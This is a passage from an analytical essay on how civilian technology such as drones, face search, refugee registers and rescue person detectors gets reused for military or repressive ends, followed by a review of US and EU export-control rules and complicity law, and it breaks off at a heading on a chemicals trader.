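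The name now also belongs to a much larger product, the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines many streams of intelligence on one screen and speeds up the choice of targets. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in 2024 opened the system to thousands of users at five US military combatant commands. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes that count to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, who linked the growth to the American campaign against Iran.

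Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign, or about 340 a day. The figure doesn't show how many of the targets the software found, how many of its suggestions were wrong, or how long anyone spent on each. Stanley was also promoting the system, which he presented as a way to make better decisions faster. That is the usual defence of such tools, and it could be true of some decisions and false of others.

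Maven's functions have also spread within the armed forces. The original project labelled objects in video. A Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said the current product has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Stanley described plans to bring supply chains and logistics into the same data. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The system is also spreading abroad, and Poland signed a contract for it in November, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

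Maven is an example of general technology adapted for military use, since the original software was not built for humanitarian work. It is relevant to rescue software because the classifier needed so few changes. Drone video required new labels and training images, and the organisation that received the results connected them to targeting.

### Consumer drones in Ukraine

DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's consumer drones. Photographers, farmers and rescue teams use them, and the company keeps a public map of people whom drones have helped save. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies began flying the same models to see over hills, correct artillery fire and drop small explosives. This was the simplest kind of reuse, because a shop-bought camera drone can watch a trench without modification.

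DJI also sold AeroScope, a receiver that detects signals from its drones and shows where each drone and its pilot are. It was intended for airports and police forces worried about careless or hostile flying, but it could also be used to find drone pilots and shell them. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, wrote to DJI that Russian forces were using AeroScope, and asked the company to block Russian-operated drones. DJI replied that it could set up a no-fly zone over Ukraine, but that the zone would ground everyone's drones. It denied deliberately degrading AeroScope for the Ukrainian side.

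On 26 April 2022 the drone maker DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. It said it opposed any use of its products to cause harm and wanted to help ensure nobody flew them in combat. Its distributors had already promised not to sell to customers who clearly planned military use.

DJI drones kept reaching the war after the suspension because volunteers and traders bought them in other countries and carried them to the front. In March 2023 The New York Times found Russian customs records of more than $12 million in drones and drone parts from China since the invasion, some of them made by DJI. Later that year Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's prime minister, estimated that his country was buying about 60% of DJI's Mavic drones. The suspension may have raised prices and slowed deliveries, but there is little sign of it on the battlefield.

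Military use of consumer drones was predictable by 2022. In 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters around Mosul, and DJI responded that year by adding no-fly zones over parts of Iraq and Syria. The company knew the general risk, but it could not know who would end up using a particular drone, which might pass through two shops and a charity before it reached a soldier.

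People also disagree about what DJI should have done. Many Ukrainians saw the drones as a means of self-defence, and a fully effective block would have hurt the country under attack, including any of its rescue teams that relied on DJI equipment. In September 2025 an American judge upheld the Pentagon's listing of DJI as a Chinese military company, which DJI had challenged. The judge reasoned that DJI's technology had military uses even though its rules prohibited them. DJI maintains that the Chinese military neither owns nor controls it.

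### Face search in Gaza

A rescue detector locates people without identifying them. Google Photos, a free album service, groups pictures that show the same face, so a user can label a relative once and find every picture of them. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers had used it in Gaza to find people on their lists.

The Israeli military's face recognition program in Gaza began as a search for the hostages Hamas took from Israel on 7 October 2023. Officers looked for their faces in videos and photographs. Once Israel's ground offensive began, the military used face recognition to look for people with ties to Hamas or other armed groups, including at checkpoints on roads along which Gazans were fleeing south. The main software came from Corsight, an Israeli company. According to officers in the program, it struggled with grainy footage and injured faces,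 so some of them also uploaded pictures of known individuals to Google Photos and searched there. One officer said the technology had sometimes wrongly marked civilians as wanted militants.

The newspaper described the case of Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet. In November 2023, soldiers picked him out of a crowd at a checkpoint as he walked with his family. They held him for two days and, by his account, beat him, then released him without explanation. The reporting does not establish which program, if either, produced his name.

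Google said that Photos is a free, publicly available product that groups similar faces and does not supply identities for unknown people. This description is accurate but irrelevant as a defence, because the officers already had the names. The Intercept then asked whether this use broke Google's rule against using Photos to cause serious and immediate harm, and the company did not say. The Israeli military declined to discuss its intelligence capabilities but said it made significant efforts to minimise harm to uninvolved people.

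The evidence comes mainly from officers who spoke anonymously. It doesn't include the number of searches, and nobody has published the accounts involved. There is also no sign that Google knew before the article appeared. Its systems would have little to distinguish an officer's album of faces from a wedding photographer's, except perhaps where the pictures came from. The case therefore differs from the better-known case of Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that was a business customer of Microsoft's cloud.

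### Refugee records and boat positions

In two other cases, the organisations had a real duty to help the people concerned, and the dispute is about what happened to information after the help began.

From 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh registered Rohingya refugees whom Myanmar's army had driven out of the country. They took photographs and fingerprints and issued cards that refugees needed to collect aid. Bangladesh then submitted refugees' data to Myanmar so that officials there could decide who might return. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021, in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent*, that the submissions included at least 830,000 names, along with biometric data.

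Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 registered refugees. Nearly all said that staff had told them only about access to aid. They received a printed receipt on which someone had ticked "yes" to sharing their data with Myanmar, but it was in English, which few of them could read. UNHCR replied that its staff had explained the data sharing, asked each family for consent, and made clear that refugees would get the same help if they refused.

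Twenty-four interviews cannot show what happened when hundreds of thousands of people registered, but the receipt is harder to dismiss. UNHCR's defence is that staff asked for consent to the transfer, which they could only have done if the agency knew that a transfer might follow. In November 2018 some refugees went on strike in the camps, partly because they feared their data would reach Myanmar. The reporting shows a transfer and a serious risk, but it does not trace a particular attack or arrest to the files.

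None of this required advanced AI, but the case is relevant because biometric matching keeps such a register usable for years. Even if a person changes their name or moves to another camp, a fingerprint taken for a food ration will still match.

The other case concerns Frontex, the European Union's border agency, which flies planes and, since 2021, a drone over the central Mediterranean. Its crews look for boats, and when they judge that one is in distress, they send its position to the region's rescue centres, including Libya's. Frontex says this saves lives, and it can when a boat is sinking.

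Libya's coast guard takes the migrants it picks up back to Libya, where many go into detention centres. UN investigators concluded in 2023 that migrants in Libya had suffered crimes against humanity, including torture and enslavement. In *Airborne Complicity* (2022), Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics compared Frontex flight tracks with records of interceptions. The Libyans tended to intercept more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew for longer. They concluded from Frontex's own data that its aircraft had contributed to the capture of close to a third of the 32,400 people whom Libyan forces took back in 2021.

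Calm weather may explain part of the daily pattern, because smugglers, pilots and coast guards all prefer it. The data on individual sightings is stronger evidence. Frontex does not deny that it sends positions, and says international law obliges it to alert the responsible rescue centres about any boat in distress. It also says it does not cooperate directly with the Libyan coast guard. The investigators object that Frontex could also routinely alert charity rescue ships, which take people to Europe, but does not.

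The two sides largely agree on how the information flowed but disagree about what to call it. The software, aircraft and coordinates could be the same whether the nearest ship took people to Sicily or to a cell in Tripoli. Unlike the makers in the other cases, Frontex was always a border agency, and its work included both rescue and enforcement, so "repurposed" is slightly misleading here.

Drone footage of rescues at sea has also been used as evidence in asylum and deportation cases. Kordoni, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Intersecting social identity and drone use in humanitarian contexts*, searched three public legal databases for such cases and found 11 completed cases from 2015 to 2021, seven of them involving asylum claims in the United Kingdom.

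In two of these, defence lawyers used the footage to confirm the route and dangers their clients had described. Prosecutors used clips from the same footage that showed defendants steering boats to support claims that they were smugglers, though the person steering such a boat may be a passenger whom the smugglers threatened.

The sample is small and contains only cases in which a court document mentions a drone, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Still, these cases are the closest match to the worry about rescue archives, and they show that stored footage can help the people in it as well as harm them. If every rescue team had been required to delete its video immediately, some of these defendants would have been protected, but others would have lost their best evidence.

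### Ring's search for lost dogs

In October 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, introduced Search Party, which looks for a lost dog in footage from nearby Ring cameras after the owner uploads a photograph. Ring turned the feature on by default. Few people noticed until the company advertised it during the Super Bowl in February 2026. DW reported that nearly 125 million people watched the game. Many viewers found the ad sinister and asked when the cameras would start looking for people.

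Within days Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate cameras for police forces across the United States. The partnership would have let camera owners share video in response to police requests. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) makes clear that Flock had nothing to do with Search Party, though news coverage often conflated the two. The integration never launched, and both companies said that no customer video had reached Flock. Ring said it cancelled because of the time and resources required. Some cities then ended or suspended their own contracts with Flock, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the change in public mood.

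An email from Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, gave some support to the fear that Search Party would be used on people. He sent it to all staff soon after the launch, and 404 Media revealed it in *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. Siminoff wrote that the company had built the feature "first for finding dogs", and that he could see a future in which Ring would "zero out crime in neighborhoods".

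Ring replied that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about long-term potential. In TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*, a spokesperson said Search Party uses detection technology built specifically for dogs and "does not process human biometrics or track people". Owners can turn it off and can decide whether to share a clip.

A detector trained only on dogs would be useless for finding a burglar, but it is the easiest part of the system to replace. It was harder to connect cameras on many private houses so that one request can search them all, and that network would work the same way with a different detector. Ring already had a separate feature, Familiar Faces, that recognises people by matching visitors against a list the owner has saved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that Ring could eventually combine this feature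 with the camera search. A June 2026 class action alleges that Familiar Faces gathers face data from customers' neighbours and visitors who never agreed to it, according to *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026).

There is no public evidence that anyone has used Ring's Search Party to find a person. It is included here because the dispute is about how it might be used in the future. Ring controls the whole pipeline and will be the first to know if the purpose changes. That puts it in an unusually good position to maintain a safeguard, but it also makes changing the purpose unusually easy, since Ring could do so with a software update.

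### What people could have seen beforehand

In most of these cases, the warning was in documents that gave a good idea of where the technology's output would go. Google's contract led to the Pentagon, the Rohingya registration form had a box about Myanmar, and Frontex had a list of the rescue centres that would receive its messages. Someone who examined only the image classifier, the fingerprint scanner or the aircraft's camera would have found nothing unusual.

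Earlier misuse of its own products gave DJI a different kind of warning. Ring's founder had written down his hopes for the feature, though only employees could read them at the time. Google Photos is the difficult case because the new user needed no contract, technical help or change to the product, and probably gave no sign that the company could have distinguished from normal use. Free products that work well without modification seem to be the hardest to monitor.

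Aid organisations have sometimes acted on signs like these. In 2014 the UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was a party to the fighting, offered to share information from its surveillance drones with humanitarian groups. Thirteen international charities agreed to treat the drones as a military asset and to use them only as a last resort. They had noticed, without needing to know how the drones worked, that the mission planned its flights around military priorities and that local people could not tell whether a drone was serving a military or a humanitarian purpose.

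Hindsight makes such signs look more reliable than they are. Many companies sell harmless things to defence ministries, and many registration forms allow data sharing that never hurts anyone. The cases show that the signs often came before a disputed use, but they cannot show how often the same signs appeared and no disputed use followed. The rescue detector has the same base-rate problem.

These cases can't establish how common harmful reuse is. Reporters look for famous companies and dramatic consequences, so tools that do their job and are never reused get little coverage. A year of the Norwegian Red Cross's drone searches presumably received less attention than one advertisement about a dog. Refusals also go unrecorded when a team quietly lets a project lapse.

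Published cases can also understate how often reuse happens, because armies and intelligence services keep their methods secret. The Gaza case became public only because officers talked, and AI providers can publish only the cases they can see. Since published cases could overstate or understate frequency, they are probably a poor guide to it. They are better evidence of how reuse happens and of what each party could have known.

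| Case | Original purpose | Route to the disputed use | What the supplier or operator knew, and when | Main evidence | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | General image recognition | The military connected object detection to the choice of targets | Google knew the customer from 2017 | Officials' statements, company replies | Google: non-offensive, with human review |
| DJI in Ukraine | Consumer photography and other civil flying | Soldiers flew the same drones | General risk clear by 2017; individual buyers mostly unknown | Open use by both armies, customs records | Opposes combat use; suspended sales in 2022 |
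| Google Photos in Gaza | Sorting personal albums | Officers searched for faces of people already on their lists | No sign that Google knew before the 2024 report | Anonymous officers | Does not identify unknown people |
| Frontex | Border surveillance and rescue | Boat positions went to Libya as well as to European centres | Frontex sent the positions itself | Flight tracks, Frontex data | The law requires alerts to rescue centres |
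| Rohingya records | Registration and access to aid | Bangladesh passed the data to Myanmar | UNHCR knew at registration that sharing was possible | 24 interviews, receipts | Refugees gave consent |
| Ring's Search Party | Finding lost dogs | None shown; critics fear searches for people | Ring controls any change | Leaked email, existing face recognition | Built for dogs; does not track people |

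## Checking the buyer and the end use with the tests of export control

In several of these cases, a supplier could have found warning signs in its own contracts and forms, but no law required it to check for them. Export control law creates a limited duty to check when goods, software or technical knowledge cross a border. It generally does not cover sales within a country, such as Google's contract with the Pentagon.

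Governments control exports in two ways. A control list describes items by their technical features, and anyone exporting a listed item needs a licence for certain destinations, even if the buyer is harmless. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or the government tells it, that the item is meant for a forbidden end use or end user. States coordinate many of their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that covers conventional arms and dual-use technology.

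### Thermal cameras and the 9-hertz line

Rescuers and soldiers both use thermal cameras to find people at night. The American list controls many of these cameras but exempts a common type if it records no more than nine frames a second (9 hertz). According to the US Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid Cameras*, an undated guide for staff who handle sensitive equipment, many manufacturers sell a "fast video" and a "slow video" version of the same model. The slow version can be exported to most countries without a licence.

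The regulation gives no reason for the number, but frame rate probably matters because a moving object travels further between pictures when the rate is lower. A car travelling at 15 metres a second moves about 1.7 metres between pictures at 9 hertz and 0.25 metres at 60 hertz. A slow camera is therefore poorly suited to aiming at a moving car, but it works almost as well as a faster one when the subject is an injured hiker lying still.

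The line is rough. The Department of Energy's examples of controlled cameras include one that can detect a person in the water from 823 metres, and a 60-hertz model whose applications include both search and rescue and wide-area surveillance. Rescuers sometimes want the faster camera, and a border patrol watching a valley might manage with the slower one. Software can also move a camera across the line. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls within the US Commerce Department, began to require a licence for software that raises the frame rate of certain cameras.

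Under American rules, whether a camera needs an export licence depends on the buyer as well as the camera's technical specifications. Even a 9-hertz camera needs one if the exporter "knows or is informed" that a military end user will receive it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) removed that requirement for close allies from March 2024. Until then, exporting a camera to an allied army required a licence even if the army only wanted to check visitors for fever. The Bureau had approved thousands of such applications and denied none, and it noted that factories outside the United States, including in China, now make similar cameras. Its figures cover only allies, so they do not show whether the rule stops sales to other armies.

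### The 2020 rule on software for aerial images

On 6 January 2020 the United States controlled a type of image-analysis software that is closer to a rescue detector. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export it to any country except Canada. The rule covered programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial images or three-dimensional maps made of measured points. A program also had to do all four of the following:

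1. Let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, on a graphical screen to collect examples of what to find and what to ignore.
2. Even out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the examples of what to find.
3. Train the network on both sets of examples.
4. Find objects in the imagery by matching their rotational pattern to that of the examples.

The rule did not cover a program that lacked even one of these features. Rescue teams normally receive a detector that is already trained, so the rule would not have covered most rescue software. It also would not have covered a detector that searches for whatever word the operator types, because the operator does not have to supply examples.

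The Bureau did not say what threat prompted the rule. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) offers a likely reason why the rule was so narrow. The government had used a temporary category for unlisted items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Officials usually discover such items when a company asks how the rules classify its product. The four conditions read like a description of a particular product, although the Bureau did not name one. The rule also left out services and the know-how needed to build the software.

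Some of the wording was much less precise. The Bureau did not define "geospatial", and Akin Gump noted that readers might wonder whether the term covered rooftop security cameras or a panoramic phone video with location data. The law firm also asked whether matching "rotational patterns" was simply something most image-recognition programs do.

The temporary category lasts one year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can extend it twice if the government has asked the other countries to adopt the same control. The United States submitted its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in time, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) granted the second extension. A third would have required a published finding by a senior official that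 it served national security or foreign policy.

The official table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* gives 6 January 2023 as the expiry date and records no later extension. CustomsMobile's copy of the table, checked in June 2026, has the same entry. After the control expired, the software fell into the class EAR99, which covers items that are subject to American export rules but are not on the list. Most EAR99 exports need no licence unless the destination, the buyer or the end use is a problem. The control ended because its time ran out, so its expiry is not evidence that officials had decided the software was harmless.

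### What an American exporter has to know

For unlisted software, much depends on what the seller knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, as it stood in August 2026, defines knowledge to include positive knowledge of a fact and "an awareness of a high probability" that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

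The definition does not specify how high the probability must be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. Under that wording, a seller who had good reason to think a buyer was 60% likely to be acting for a forbidden army would have counted as knowing. Under the current wording, the seller could argue that 60% is not high. Civil and criminal liability involve further tests.

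The government can inform an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence, regardless of the exporter's own opinion of the buyer. In August 2022 it used this power to require the chip maker Nvidia to get a licence before sending its most advanced AI chips to China.

Otherwise, sellers follow the guidance in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. If nothing about an order looks abnormal, they can generally rely on what the customer tells them. If there is a red flag, they must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination. They may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. If they are still concerned, they must drop the sale or submit the facts to the Bureau, normally as a licence application. This spares sellers from questioning ordinary customers, but they may never question a buyer whose false story is consistent.

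The guidance also tells firms not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy would not protect a firm from liability and would usually count against it. The technical lead who told Widder and Nafus that he ought to stay out of customer conversations may have remained ignorant of the end use, but his employer probably did not, because the law can treat a firm as knowing what any of its employees knows.

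### Naming the buyer

A government can also publish the names of buyers it distrusts. In October 2019 the United States added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to send them any item subject to American export rules, even unlisted ones. Twenty were police bodies or related institutions in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The Commerce Department said the organisations were implicated in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Hikvision and SenseTime objected, and China's government denied the abuses.

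A seller can check who a customer is much more easily than what the customer will do with the product. But the listing restricted what these companies could buy from American suppliers, and did not stop them selling cameras or software to police forces elsewhere. Listed companies can also try to buy through other companies. The Bureau's red flags therefore include a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed company, and a new customer that requests an item designed for a former customer now on the list.

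Another red flag is partial ownership of a foreign company by a listed one. An exporter that knows of such an owner must work out the size of the owner's share. The Bureau suspended this red flag from November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Unless the Bureau has extended the suspension, exporters now have to apply the red flag again.

### The European catch-all for surveillance

The European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation includes a catch-all rule aimed specifically at surveillance abuses. The regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use product "specially designed" to watch people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. Under Article 5, exporting such an item when it is not on the EU's control list can require a licence if it may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

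The national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. An exporter that learns of a forbidden purpose through its own checks must report it to the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The European Commission published guidelines on these checks in October 2024. According to a summary in the trade publication WorldECR (2024), exporters should consider how someone could misuse the item, look into the parties to the sale, and plan how to prevent or reduce harm. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024) adds that exporters should do this for every transaction, and that marketing which emphasises covert capabilities is a red flag. The guidelines do not bind exporters, according to Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch All Controls*, but the regulation does.

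Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined the guidelines when they came out. The guidelines define "aware" as having positive knowledge of the intended misuse. This seems harder to establish than the American "high probability", although the regulation lets member states act on an exporter's grounds for suspicion. An item is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development. Surveillance is covert if a person "cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance".

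These definitions leave it unclear whether facial recognition is covered. Under the guidelines, software for analysing stored video could qualify, but many of the most worrying systems use street cameras in plain view. Bromley and Maletta find it hard to see how such a system would count as covert.

Rescue software could easily be used to watch people covertly, because they may well not notice a drone high above a forest. But the developers designed it to find lost people, so covert surveillance was not its main purpose. The guidelines extend the checks to components, but a component would also have to meet the "specially designed" test. Article 5 therefore works best for tools meant for spying from the start, and will probably not cover a rescue detector that an integrator builds into a surveillance system.

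Older European catch-all controls cover weapons of mass destruction, military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. Under these rules, "military end use" includes building an item into a weapon, so a detector that an exporter knows will go into an armed drone for an embargoed country could need a licence. It is less clear that the rule would apply if soldiers only ran the detector on a laptop.

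Bromley and Maletta reported in 2024 that exporters and authorities had rarely used Article 5, probably partly because exporters did not understand how to apply it. Businesses had asked for practical examples, but the final guidelines contained none.

### An order from a rescue charity's reseller

Suppose a small American company sells rugged laptops with software that finds people in drone video and tracks them. A foreign distributor that the company has never dealt with orders 60 laptops and says they are for a mountain rescue charity. The charity's website mentions 15 volunteers and two drones.

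| Fact about the order | Possible innocent explanation | Is it a red flag? |
|---|---|---|
| A distributor is buying for someone else | Small charities often use dealers | Yes, if the final user is uncertain |
| The software must work without an internet connection | Mountains often have no signal | No |
| It must follow moving people at night | Confused people wander | No |
| The order is for 60 laptops | Several teams may be sharing it | Yes, because it far exceeds the charity's apparent needs |
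| The distributor declines the usual training | The volunteers may know the software | Yes |
| The final delivery address is a freight forwarder | The forwarder may handle customs | Yes |
| The distributor avoids saying whether it will re-export the laptops | It may not have understood the question | Yes |

Most of the red flags here come from a mismatch between the order and the supposed buyer, so a seller who reviews only the software could miss them. Offline use and night tracking might worry an outsider most, but they are not red flags in this case.

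The company has to hold the order while it makes enquiries. It should check everyone involved against the government's combined list of restricted parties. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* reports that the Bureau encourages this check. The company should also ask the distributor who will use each laptop and where. A sensible employee would also call the charity, using a number that did not come from the distributor.

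The charity may confirm that it is buying for 20 rescue teams, send their names and addresses, and explain that one team already trains the others. The company can then ship the laptops if the forwarder is only an intermediate stop and the teams will keep them. But if the charity says it ordered four laptops and knows nothing about the other 56, the company must drop the sale or take the facts to the Bureau.

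The distributor might instead admit that the other 56 are for the country's border police. The company would then know the end use, but the sale could still be lawful without a licence if the laptops and software are unlisted, the country is not under embargo, the police are not a restricted party, and no other end-use rule applies. The company would have to correct the paperwork, since American law prohibits misrepresentation in export documents. A European seller might not need a licence either, because the software's main purpose was rescue. The company could still refuse the sale under its own customer rules.

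### Where AI falls outside the tests

The check in the reseller example depends on having an order to examine, which published research and open-source code usually lack. American export rules do not apply to certain software and information that are published or arise during fundamental research, according to a footnote in guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). A university can generally put a person detector on a public website without a licence, and a listed company can download it. In most cases, the company that had to question a distributor about 60 laptops could also publish the same program for anyone to use.

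Hosted models raise a different difficulty, because using one from abroad is generally not an export of the model. An export usually involves sending an item out of the country or releasing controlled knowledge to a foreigner. When a customer abroad sends images to a model on an American server and gets coordinates back, the model stays on the server. The provider may, however, see more of what the customer is doing than a laptop seller would. Separate rules also restrict Americans from supporting certain weapons programmes and military intelligence users, even if nothing crosses a border.

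The Bureau has a red flag for companies that rent out computing power, but it mainly concerns the model itself leaving the country. It applies when a provider helps certain foreign-owned customers train a model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, fall under a control from January 2025. That control covers unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind and not enforce the rule behind the control, but the Bureau's definitions still referred to the control in August 2026.

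Even if officials enforced a limit on training computation, they would learn little from it about a model's purpose. The 9-hertz video limit is somewhat useful because slow video is good enough for many searches but makes it harder to aim at a moving target. A general AI model has no obvious equivalent, since the same model can write a grant application or the code that connects a detector to a dispatch desk. A limit based on a person detector's accuracy would be worse, because it would restrict the detectors that miss the fewest lost people.

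### The dispute over wider controls

The European Parliament and campaign groups complain that current export control lists are too narrow, and want them to cover biometric tools. A July 2024 proposal would have added facial recognition to the American list. Bromley and Maletta's account supports the complaint. The EU has added five categories of cyber-surveillance tools since 2013, all designed for police and intelligence agencies. Tools with real civilian uses remain unlisted because governments fear disrupting the legitimate cybersecurity trade. For example, a scanner that finds weaknesses in a network can help the network's owner fix them or help an attacker get in.

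Broad control lists can also hinder researchers. Akin Gump noted on the day the 2020 geospatial rule took effect that a company in the United States would need a licence to show the source code to most foreign employees on work visas, even if the employee had written it. A broad control on person detection could similarly slow rescue research, much of which is international, unless the researchers published everything.

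Aid workers could also lose equipment they need. The Department of Energy's guide says that thermal cameras of any speed may not go to Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, which it calls terrorist-supporting countries. That list is out of date, since the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006 and Sudan in 2020. But a ban meant to keep cameras from a country's army also keeps them from rescuers there. Licences can make exceptions, but a review that takes weeks is little help to a team searching collapsed buildings.

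Supporters of wider controls can reply that some delay is worth accepting if it keeps a tool from a police force that tortures people. That argument is strong when the police cannot easily get the tool elsewhere, but much weaker for person detectors, which anyone can download. A licence requirement for those would mostly burden the sellers who obey it. A complete tracking system is harder to replace because someone has to connect it to the buyer's cameras, train the staff and repair it. Controls on those systems and services would affect integrators, who usually know the customer, but not most published research.

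Bromley and Maletta propose less drastic changes. They want officials and campaign groups to develop case studies, real or fictional, that show exporters when Article 5 applies. They also want the EU's guide to assessing arms exports to cover a buyer's record of using surveillance tools. Finally, they suggest common European rules on how governments buy and use such tools. These rules could cover a police force that obtains its software within its own country, where export control does not apply.

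## When a maker counts as knowing about harmful use

An exporter that ignores a red flag may break a licensing rule. If the buyer then tortures or kills people, prosecutors and victims may also accuse the exporter of helping. Whether they succeed depends heavily on what the exporter knew. Most court decisions on how much knowledge is enough involve ordinary goods such as pesticide, industrial chemicals and network equipment.

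### Grades of knowledge

The table applies the law's main distinctions to a company that sells a person detector to a police force that tortures prisoners.

| Grade | The supplier's state of mind | Where it is enough for liability |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wants to help the police find people to torture | Everywhere; the International Criminal Court's treaty appears to require it |
| Actual knowledge | It knows what the police will do, but only wants to be paid | War crimes tribunals since 1945, French complicity law, the American terrorism statute in the Twitter case below |
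| Wilful blindness | It strongly suspects and takes care not to find out | American courts, which treat this as knowledge |
| Recklessness | It sees a real risk and sells anyway | Dutch criminal law, if the supplier also accepted the risk |
| Should have known | It never considered the matter, though a careful company would have | Negligence suits, but not normally complicity in a crime |

In 2011, the US Supreme Court ruled in the case of a Hong Kong company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids learning it. American export rules define knowledge in a similar way.

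It is less settled whether a supplier must intend to assist a crime or only know that it is doing so. The International Criminal Court's treaty covers people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, which on a literal reading would exclude a supplier who only wanted the money. *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, notes that some experts read "purpose" more loosely, to include awareness that a crime will follow in the ordinary course of events. The judges surveyed the case law and found that other international tribunals have nearly always required only knowledge, and that awareness of a "substantial likelihood" of assisting a crime is enough. Two other American appeals courts had required purpose. The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in 2026 on grounds unrelated to this survey.

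A supplier who knows about the harmful use is an accomplice only if the help had a substantial effect on the crime. Helping to find the victims can be enough. A Nuremberg tribunal held Waldemar Klingelhoefer, who served with the German killing units, responsible for murders because he had located Communist officials and handed over lists of them. The tribunal for Rwanda reached a similar conclusion about an army chaplain who pointed out Tutsi refugees to soldiers. The Ninth Circuit conceded that supplying identification technology differs somewhat from naming victims, but did not think the difference mattered if the technology was essential to finding them.

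### The pesticide firm

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control firm. The firm arranged sales of Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. Its customers included the SS, which used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz. The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the British executed both. It acquitted the senior technician, Joachim Drosihn.

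Everyone agreed that the gas had lawful uses, so the main question at trial was whether the men knew it was also being used to kill people. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, a report on the trial, the prosecutor admitted that Tesch had very little direct information about what the SS did. Much of the evidence came from office staff. A bookkeeper testified that he had seen a travel report in which Tesch described a meeting with army leaders about killing Jews with prussic acid, the poison in Zyklon B, and offered to train SS men to do it. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that the gas was being used on people. Tesch denied all of this.

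The prosecutor also pointed to the size of the deliveries to Auschwitz, which reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944. Weinbacher's lawyer countered persuasively that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so even mass murder would hardly have shown in the sales figures. The judge advocate, who summed up the case for the court, thought the prosecution's strongest argument was that a businessman like Tesch must have known every detail of his firm.

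The judge advocate told the court there was no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew. But Weinbacher ran the firm while Tesch travelled, for up to 200 days a year, and earned a commission on its profits. The court gave no reasons for its verdict, but it must have inferred his knowledge largely from his position, which seems a weak basis for a death sentence.

Drosihn had visited several camps and said he had told Tesch that he saw things there contrary to human dignity. But he had no part in sales. The judge advocate advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, knowing how they were used could not make him guilty. An engineer who learns what a customer is doing but has no say over the contract is in a similar position.

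Knowledge also distinguished this firm's case from that of the much larger chemical company IG Farben. A Nuremberg tribunal later acquitted IG Farben managers over sales of poison gas to the SS because the evidence did not show that they knew of its criminal use.

### The chemicals trader

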